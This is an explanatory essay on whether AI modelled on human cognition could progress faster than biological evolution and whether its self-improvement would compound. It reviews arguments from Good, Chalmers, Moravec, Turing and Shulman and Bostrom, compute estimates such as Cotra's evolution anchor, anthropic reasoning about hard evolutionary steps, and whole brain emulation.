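# Would AI built by imitating human cognition progress faster than biological evolution, and would its self-improvement compound?

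## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as reasoning, planning, using language and designing other machines. Biological evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that engineers will need far less time, because they can plan and can study a finished brain. Most of them also argue that a machine that matched people at designing machines could take over that work, and that each improvement would then help to bring about the next. The British statistician I. J. Good named this expected runaway an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The idea is somewhat older than the name. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the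 Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, begin their list of earlier discussions with Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared the making of a thinking machine with evolution.

Without its dates and details, the argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection, which has no foresight, produced human intelligence.
2. People who study or copy that product can build its equal in far less time.
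3. Whoever can build its equal can also improve on it.
4. The improved machine does the design work, and the gains compound: each one adds to the power that produces the next.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others, so it helps to see what each one rests on.

### Natural selection and its product

Natural selection changes a population when some inherited variants leave more offspring than others. *Understanding Evolution*, a chapter in an OpenStax textbook, gives the example of tortoises in a drought. Those with longer necks reach more leaves, so more of them survive to breed, and their offspring inherit the long necks. Over time only long-necked tortoises remain. Variants arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection doesn't favor a change that would help only in combination with another change a thousand generations later. In directed design, by contrast, the designer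 chooses each change for a reason instead of waiting for a useful random one.

Natural selection produced cognition, which is what a brain does when it perceives, remembers, learns, reasons and decides. For this argument, intelligence can be loosely defined as how well a system does these things across a wide range of tasks.

### Building an equal

The philosopher David Chalmers makes the simplest case for a short route to human-level AI in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence to guide it, so people, who are intelligent, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. He concedes that an opponent can reject this by arguing that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or that its history was too complex for anyone to duplicate.

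Chalmers's version doesn't explain why intelligence should save so much time. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, offered an explanation in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test everything in the real world. People can ask "what if" in their heads and reject a bad plan before trying it. Vinge claimed that this lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He didn't show how he arrived at that figure, and it applies to solving particular problems, which is a much smaller task than building a mind.

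In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil counts speed as part of intelligence because most IQ tests are timed. He gives evolution an IQ barely above zero, since its designs took billions of years. He argues that humans will have taken only some thousands of years to outdo evolution, and that the machines they build will outdo them in turn. This comparison favors humans, because those thousands of years start from a brain that evolution had already supplied. The human achievements he counts also include machines that nobody had built in 1999, so his score is better read as a forecast than as evidence for one.

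Good (1965) brought imitation into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He held that the designers of such a machine would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, which ultraintelligent machines would design on principles of their own. So in Good's account, imitation starts the process, but later machines need not resemble a brain.

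"Imitation" can mean two different things. Imitating mechanism means building a machine that works as the brain works, in detail or in principle. Imitating behaviour means training a machine to reproduce what people write, choose or do, without a theory of how they do it. Today's leading systems draw on both. They are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training sets the weights. The network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures how far that output is from the desired one, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over an enormous number of examples produces a network that performs the task, although no programmer wrote down the rules it follows. A network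 trained on sentences that people wrote learns to imitate human behaviour, but its mechanism only slightly resembles the brain's.

### Going past the equal

Three years before his better-known paper, Good (1962) gave a reason why engineers who matched the human brain would not stop there. He claimed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The argument depends on the small cost of going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton. If human minds differ only by small changes to one basic design, then a builder who has the design is already close to exceeding any particular person. Good mostly asserted this rather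 than arguing for it.

In a 1965 paper quoted by Chalmers, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and it would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Researchers now call this kind of loop, in which AI systems help design more capable AI systems that then contribute more, recursive self-improvement.

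Chalmers reasons that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, its best design will be better than any design people could have come up with. Since people designed the machine itself, its best design will also be better than the machine, and that successor can in turn design a machine better than itself.

To keep the stages apart he introduces three labels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human.
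- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each stage has its own premise. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI, the extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+, and the amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++. Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether the machines are conscious. He also adds the condition "absent defeaters" throughout. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. His conclusion is therefore about what such systems could do if they used that capacity.

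Writers differ on how capable a machine must be to start an intelligence explosion. Good requires a machine that far surpasses any individual, while Muehlhauser and Salamon require systems whose capabilities far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole. The difference matters because large groups design machines, so a machine that outdid every individual engineer might still fall short of the whole profession.

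### How the steps come apart

Good's reasoning, even as Chalmers tidies it up, shows that each machine can have a better successor, but not how much better. Chalmers therefore adds what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument for amplification, and the most promising place for an opponent to attack. In his example of how it could fail, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, as Good said it would, but there would be no explosion, because the machines would never get 22 per cent above where they started.

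People could therefore match the brain quickly without self-improvement compounding. They could copy a brain perfectly and still not know how to build anything more intelligent, which is why Chalmers asks whether the method that first produces AI is "extendible". They might also improve their machines for decades with little help from the machines, since a system can be more intelligent in most respects and no better at design. Chalmers points out that self-improvement could also start far below the human level and in principle reach that level, if a system could improve itself or design a better successor. He doubts that such systems are easy to find.

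"Faster" also refers to two different comparisons. The claim that people can build a mind faster than natural selection did compares people with natural selection, while the claim about what happens afterwards compares machines with people. A ratio from the first comparison does not carry over to the second. Vinge carries it over by analogy, saying that machines that run simulations at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals. Such an analogy can suggest what to investigate, but it cannot supply a rate. Chalmers gives the stages separate timescales, allowing centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each stage after it. When he argues that the later stages will go faster, he adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

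Faster hardware is a separate way for progress to compound. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and credits the argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985. If designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. Physics rules out an endless series, but the example shows that machines could get faster without getting more intelligent. Chalmers notes that the reverse is equally possible.

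Most forecasts with dates are about when machines will reach or exceed human-level intelligence, and their record is mixed. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. A missed date suggests that the forecaster was too optimistic about building the machine, but neither a missed date nor a correct one is much evidence about how fast progress would be once the machine existed.

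### A scale for progress

Whether gains in intelligence grow or shrink depends on how intelligence is measured, and there is no agreed scale. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, a quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 looks explosive, but its logarithm to base 2 goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and looks steady. He suggests either requiring a measure that agrees well enough with ordinary judgments of intelligence, or replacing intelligence with a narrower capacity, such as programming ability, that systems could use to build other systems with more of it. The second option leaves open the substantive question of whether an explosion in programming ability would also bring the abilities that people care about, for instance in medicine.

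Research on present-day AI can partly avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by measuring compute and algorithmic efficiency instead. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as one multiplication. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If training a network to a given standard takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and a better method later needs only half as many, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. The distinction matters for compounding because more compute requires more chips and electricity, which take time and money to produce, while better algorithms come from research, the work that AI systems would be taking over. Efficiency is still only a stand-in for intelligence. Doubling it halves the compute needed for the same capability, but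 does not measure how much more capability the saved compute would produce.

### Two families of objection

Objections from complexity apply mainly to the claim that people can match the brain soon, and secondarily to the claim that they can go beyond it. On this view, cognition is so intricate that understanding it, or reproducing it without understanding it, will take much longer than the comparison with natural selection suggests. Vinge, though confident, described a version of this objection himself. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of the day might have been as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. If so, he wrote, the runaway might never come, and hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate such complex design work.

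Objections from diminishing returns concern compounding. On this view, the machines may come, and may even do the research, but each further gain will take more effort than the last, so better designers will face harder problems. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious of the obstacles that lie in the structure of intelligence itself.

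## How design could be faster than natural selection

The path of a single inherited change shows why engineers might outpace natural selection. Suppose a copying error in a sperm or an egg gives a monkey a slightly better memory for where fruit ripens. Most such errors do nothing or do harm. The monkey must then grow up, find a mate and raise young, and selection favors the change only if the better memory leads the monkey to leave more young. Each of those young has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the change.

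Population geneticists estimate that a new variant whose carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than average has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the population. Otherwise it dies out, usually within a few generations, because a handful of accidents can remove every carrier. Spreading through a population of 10,000 takes roughly 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Many variants can spread at the same time, though, and a large population produces more of them, which partly makes up for how slowly each one spreads.

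In evolution, every intermediate form also has to survive and reproduce. A lineage cannot pass through a stage at which the animals cannot feed themselves, even if it would lead to a much better brain. Engineers, by contrast, can leave an engine in pieces for a year while they work on it.

Natural selection looks even more wasteful as a way to produce intelligence, because it was not directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and that where animals die young, the ability to learn may never help enough to outweigh its disadvantages. Much of the selection on Earth has gone into other things, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Lethal mutations keep recurring no matter how many carriers they have killed. A population can also get stuck at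 a local optimum, where every small change makes a design worse even though some large change would improve it. An engineer can notice and avoid most of these problems, and can share findings in writing without waiting for a new generation.

### Turing's experimenter

Turing (1950) reached the comparison with evolution through a practical problem. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people would need some fifty years, provided that nothing went into the wastepaper basket. He wanted a quicker way, and proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. Turing matched the parts of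 this procedure to the parts of evolution:

- The structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material.
- Changes to the child machine correspond to mutations.
- The experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

Turing hoped that teaching one machine, then trying another and comparing them, would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a fix.

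A lot depends on finding the cause of a machine's weakness. Later in the same paper, Turing says that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it. An experimenter in that position can still compare machines and keep the better one, but that is selective breeding, and only the first of Turing's reasons for expecting faster progress than evolution applies to it.

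Turing favored including a random element in the search for good machine behavior, because he thought there were probably many good ways for a machine to behave. He gives the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits (the answer is 81). One can test 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random. The systematic search may have to go through a long range with no solutions first, while the random search may test the same number twice, which matters little if there are many solutions. A designer can use either method, but evolution has to search at random because nothing keeps a record of the genetic combinations that have already failed.

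He also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment alone. The pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Natural selection is about as uninformative. The only feedback from an animal's whole life is its number of surviving offspring, which gives almost no information about which of its thousands of inherited traits helped.

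### Changing every parameter at once

Gradient descent, the weight-shifting procedure that trains most neural networks, gets much more out of each trial, and it works even when nobody understands the network. For each parameter (a weight or other adjustable number), the algorithm calculates a slope, which is how fast the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed the same. It then changes all the parameters together by one rule:

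new value = old value − step size × slope

Suppose a toy network has two weights, both 0.5, and is given an example whose inputs are 1 and 2. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 2.25. The slope of the error is −3 for the first weight and −6 for the second, so slightly raising either weight would reduce the error, and raising the second would reduce it about twice as much. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.65 and 0.8, the output rises to 2.25, and the squared error drops to about 0.56.

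Backpropagation calculates all the slopes in one pass from a network's output back to its input, which takes roughly twice as much computation as producing the output. Finding them by changing one weight at a time would take a separate run for every weight, and large networks have billions. In a network with a million weights, a small random mutation to all of them typically changes the error by less than a thousandth as much as an equally large step along the slopes would, and half the time it increases the error.

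Every adjustment therefore has a reason, which makes gradient descent directed design in a minimal sense. But it has no foresight beyond the next small step, it requires an error that varies smoothly with the parameters, and it can settle at a point where no small change helps. It also adjusts only the numbers within a design. People decide how the units connect, which examples to use and what to count as an error, and much of that work is still Turing's procedure of trying variants and judging them. Some of it also uses evolutionary search, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, where a language model generates the mutations.

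None of this gives an overall speed ratio, because one update to a network is not equivalent to one generation of animals. A generation tests whole bodies in a real environment, while an update tests a network on a batch of examples.

### Moravec's comparison of rates

The roboticist Hans Moravec did offer a ratio. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, compared the largest nervous systems of each geological period with the memory of the large computers of each decade. These are some of his pairings:

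| Animals | Neurons | Computers of | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals, 570 million years ago | a few hundred | 1940 | a few hundred |
| Earliest vertebrates, 470 million years ago | 100,000 | 1955 | 100,000 |
| Amphibians, 370 million years ago | a few million | 1965 | millions |
| Small mammals, 220 million years ago | several hundred million | 1985 | 100 million |
| Apes, 30 million years ago | 20 billion | 2000 | tens of billions |

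From the first row to the last, biology took 540 million years and engineering took 60, a ratio of nine million to one. Moravec rounds the figures, saying that computers grew about as much in a decade as nervous systems did in a hundred million years, and concludes that people are re-evolving mind, "in a fashion", at ten million times the original speed.

He admits that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary, and correctly adds that a different ratio would leave the slope unchanged. A bigger problem is that both columns count parts rather than abilities. A computer of 1965 had as many bits as an amphibian has neurons, but it could do almost nothing that an amphibian does. The two columns also grew for different reasons. Engineers added memory because customers wanted it, whereas nothing pushed animals steadily towards larger brains. The figure of ten million therefore fairly summarises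 how fast one kind of hardware grew, but it is little guide to how fast anyone can produce a mind.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) made a separate estimate of the brain's computing power, based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina reports on about a million points of an image ten times a second. Moravec reckoned that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such report, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s, and this has held up fairly well. A graphics card that costs around $2,000 now performs on the order of 100 trillion operations a second, which is numerically equal to 100 million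 MIPS, although the operations are not strictly comparable.

His forecasts of ability were less accurate. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted person-sized robots with the cognitive abilities of a lizard by 2010, able to vacuum, dust and take out the garbage, and human-level robots by 2040. By 2010 people could buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but nobody sold a person-sized robot that did general household chores. His 1978 forecast was also too early. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he put the gap between computers and the brain at a factor of a million and thought the industry could close it in ten years, but in 2000 he wrote that the personal computers of 1999 were still a million times too weak.

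Language models have not followed the order of development that Moravec expected. He thought machines would pass through lizard, mouse and monkey stages in roughly the order that evolution did. Language models now write essays and computer programs, which no mouse or monkey can do, but they did not first acquire a lizard's competence at moving about. Skipping stages makes it less meaningful to compare how fast AI and evolution move through them.

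### What it would cost to run evolution again

Even a builder with no insight into intelligence could still, in principle, create it by simulating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom call the case for this the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and they tried to estimate how much computing it would take.

Testing each candidate takes the most computation, because it means simulating the candidate's brain while it develops and acts. The estimate therefore starts with the number of neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, a deliberately generous assumption, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations per simulated second. Models that lump neurons together might take a hundredth or a thousandth of that. A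 model that reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour takes about 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to ten thousand times more than that.

They concluded that a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to run a billion years of this in one year. The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so their range comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total. The lower end looks too low. The inputs they list multiply to at least 10³⁴ operations per second, a thousand times more than they state, which raises the minimum total to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

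Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, made a simpler estimate in 2020, in a report on when someone might be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She used six biological quantities, or anchors, as guesses at the compute required. In the summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI systems, the evolution anchor equates that requirement with all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her sum:

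10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The 10¹⁶ seconds stand for about a billion years, rounded down. Each animal is assigned the figure for a nematode, a tiny worm, because small creatures make up almost all of the population. Cotra's animals together perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the same amount that Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons would require at one operation per second each. The two estimates agree at the low end, but this is not independent confirmation because they share most of their assumptions.

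For comparison, Epoch AI gave the largest known training run, as of July 2026, as that of xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many such figures are educated guesses. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative, for instance, because it rests on the likely size of related models. Newer systems may also have used more compute than anyone outside the companies knows. Against the published figure, the estimates look like this:

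| Estimate | FLOP | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 6 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, reaching Cotra's figure would take about twenty years, but limits on money, chips and electricity will probably slow growth before then.

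These numbers matter less than their size suggests, because nobody has to repeat the whole history. The sum includes all the neural activity of every worm that ever lived, and almost none of that activity was a search for better ways of thinking. Cotra treats 10⁴¹ as a soft upper bound, on the grounds that the methods people devise should be at least as efficient as natural selection, and she gave the anchor only 10 per cent of the weight in her forecast. Nobody knows how far below that bound the true requirement lies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that avoiding evolution's obvious inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and say that they know of no good basis for choosing among these. On Cotra's figure, a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would make a re-run affordable already, while a saving of 5 would leave it about two billion times too expensive.

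There are two reasons to doubt that this ceiling is high enough, and the first is the environment. In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that evolution acted on animals in a complicated world, not on neurons by themselves, so a simulation would need computation for the world as well. He thinks the resulting error could be many orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates that include 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules. One reader replied to Sempere on the Effective Altruism Forum that the simulated creatures might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom had similarly thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence would be the one that copied nature most closely, and suggested that an artificial one built to reward abstract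 reasoning might work better. No experiment has settled this, because nobody has evolved general intelligence in either kind of environment.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid the problem by estimating computation from energy. They say they converted the solar energy that the Earth receives into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or a human body. This gave upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. These results are hard to reconcile with the method they describe. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth, and a brain runs on about 20 watts. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a common estimate, a billion years of sunlight would power more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Either the calculation counts only a tiny part of the sunlight or it contains a mistake. Ahuja and Schmidt presented the work as an unpolished draft, so it is safer not to treat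 it as lowering the upper bound.

In hindsight, Cotra's method looks better than her dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error in her forecast, which centred on the 2050s, to algorithmic progress. She had assumed improvement of about 30 per cent a year, and later data suggest about 200 per cent. The extreme anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and the lowest roughly cancelled out. (The essay gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's sum comes to 10⁴¹.) *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, is harsher, arguing that estimating the compute required was the hard part of the task and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Researchers have been reducing the compute needed for a given capability much faster than she assumed, which is another reason to expect design to need far less compute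 than the ceiling.

The other doubt about the ceiling is that evolution on Earth may have been lucky. The estimate covers only one run of evolution on one planet. If most such runs fail to produce intelligence, a builder who wanted to count on success would have to run many of them.

### Does evolution's success show that the problem is easy?

Moravec liked to compare AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought natural intelligence should give engineers the same confidence. The comparison establishes that AI is possible. It also fits the observation that engineers need not copy the original closely, since airliners don't flap their wings. But it is much weaker evidence of how soon engineers will succeed. They have always been able to study plants, for example, yet they still cannot build a machine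 that makes copies of itself out of soil, air and sunlight.

The stronger claim is what Shulman and Bostrom call the argument from problem difficulty. It holds that because evolution produced human intelligence, producing it was not extremely hard for evolutionary processes, and is therefore not extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably do it before long. Shulman and Bostrom note that the step from evolution to engineers needs independent grounds for some optimism about engineers. Someone with enough of that optimism would not need the argument, because they would already believe that clever engineers could solve even problems that blind search could not.

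Most of their paper concerns the earlier step, from "evolution did it" to "it was not hard for evolution". They ask the reader to imagine two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems improve smoothly into brains like ours, and human-level intelligence appears on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, the inhabitants of any planet where it did appear would find that evolution had produced them. This kind of bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only places where observers evolved have anyone to observe them.

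Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from one's own existence, and the two leading answers have very different implications. Shulman and Bostrom explain them with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, find that your room is among the first ten, and have to decide how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

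Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in some reference class, such as all the people God created. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms on heads but had a 1 in 100 chance on tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you saw your room number, it was a hundred times as likely as heads. The room number then shifts the odds back by the same factor, making heads and tails equally likely.

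Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, human existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every member of the class evolved, however rare evolved intelligence may be. Under SIA, human existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if all the biological evidence favored the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one, a consistent user of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily.

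That is a lot of confidence to get from almost no observation, and Shulman and Bostrom expect some readers to object. They mention an even stranger consequence of SIA, which is that anyone who gives any finite probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does. People who accept such results can treat the evolutionary argument as safe from selection effects. Others need evidence that selection effects don't undermine, and some such evidence exists.

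One kind of evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability independently. Humans were bound to find that their own ancestors had evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but they were not bound to find similar abilities in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, memory, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without any training for the task, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

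So getting from a worm's nervous system to fairly flexible learning and tool use was probably not a freak event. But an octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution could never have extended to the human level, just as the programs that beat people at chess turned out to be hard to adapt to anything else. All these lineages also inherited nervous systems from a shared ancestor, so comparing them can't reveal whether the first neurons were a nearly impossible stroke of luck. In slides on the subject, Shulman lists three possibilities that remain open under SSA: human-level intelligence may be relatively easy to evolve, there may be a hard step between the abilities of a crow and those of a person, or the common ancestor's brain may by rare luck have had a design that was easy to extend.

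The comparison with flight is weakest on this point. Flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, which is good evidence that it was not especially hard to evolve. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once, as far as anyone knows. Part of the reason may be that the first species to reach it takes over the niche. Humans have driven many species to extinction, and the first species to reach this level on any planet might always prevent a second from doing so, even where the second would otherwise have evolved in time.

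The other kind of evidence is timing. Life on Earth took about four billion years to produce a technological species, and the Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in a little over a billion more. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing suggests intelligence is hard to evolve. If intelligence typically evolved in much less time than a planet has available, we would expect to have appeared early in the Earth's habitable period. A typical time close to the period available would be a coincidence, because nothing connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. That leaves the possibility that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, and that we are on one of the rare planets where it evolved anyway.

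The same reasoning also limits how many improbable steps there can have been. A step is hard if evolution would on average need longer than the planet's habitable period to take it. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the idea with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Among people who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time. Even a lock that would take a million years on average takes them about a quarter of an hour, because anyone who needed much longer didn't finish within the hour.

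The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets where intelligence appears in time, the share where it appears within the first fraction f of the available time is fⁿ. The Earth has used about four fifths of its available time. With seven hard steps, about 21 per cent of such planets would have finished as early as ours (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21), as Hanson calculated. With twenty steps the share falls to about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it is around two in ten billion. Evolution on Earth therefore probably involved few hard steps. It is also very unlikely that more than one of them occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

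This limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so a single step could be arbitrarily improbable. The model also assumes that a completed step is permanent, although a catastrophe could wipe out the organisms that carried it. Nor can it be used to detect quick dead ends, such as a poor design for a nervous system that usually spreads first and blocks a better one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support. They think the evidence rules out many ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve, but they grant that it is still consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, unless one accepts SIA.

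For an engineer, where the hard steps in evolution occurred matters as much as how many there were. If they were the origin of life or of complex cells, they have little bearing on AI, because computers run on electricity and do not need a metabolism. Even a hard step in the evolution of the brain would mainly be an obstacle for people searching for a design from scratch. If human-level intelligence arises on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it has already arisen on this one, and human brains are available to study. Someone who copies the brain does not have to repeat the search, but does need instruments that can record how a brain is put together and some way of telling which details matter.

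## Copying how the brain works

Engineers can imitate the brain's mechanism by copying one brain in detail or by borrowing the principles on which brains work. The first approach, whole brain emulation, is a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what this would require, following a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

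An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in that person's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. A true emulation would contain that memory, if the person had it.

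Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and an emulation that behaved like a person would count as AI. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build machines that use the same processes. How soon emulation could produce human-level AI depends on practical work.

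### From tissue to a running program

The first step is to scan a dead brain. Technicians chemically fix it, set it in resin, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the participants in the Oxford workshop thought the images would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

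Tracing turns the images into a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Software follows each fibre through thousands of slices, and people correct its mistakes, such as merging two neurons into one or ending a fibre too early. The software also marks the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals.

The map then needs rules that make it compute. In one common simplification, a neuron adds up its incoming signals, loses a little of the total at each step, and fires when the total reaches a threshold:

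new voltage = 0.95 × old voltage + incoming signal

Suppose the threshold is 10. A steady signal of 1 would push the voltage towards 20, so the neuron crosses the threshold after 14 steps, fires and starts again from zero. A steady signal of 0.4 never takes the voltage past 8, so the neuron doesn't fire. If the real threshold were 7, that weaker signal would make it fire. An electron microscope doesn't show the threshold or the rate of loss, so modellers have to measure them in living cells, infer them or guess.

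Running the model takes a very large computer, as well as a simulated body and surroundings. In the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations per second. They think memory and moving data between chips are now bigger obstacles than arithmetic speed. Even a model of a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the leading chips of 2025 held 288 gigabytes each.

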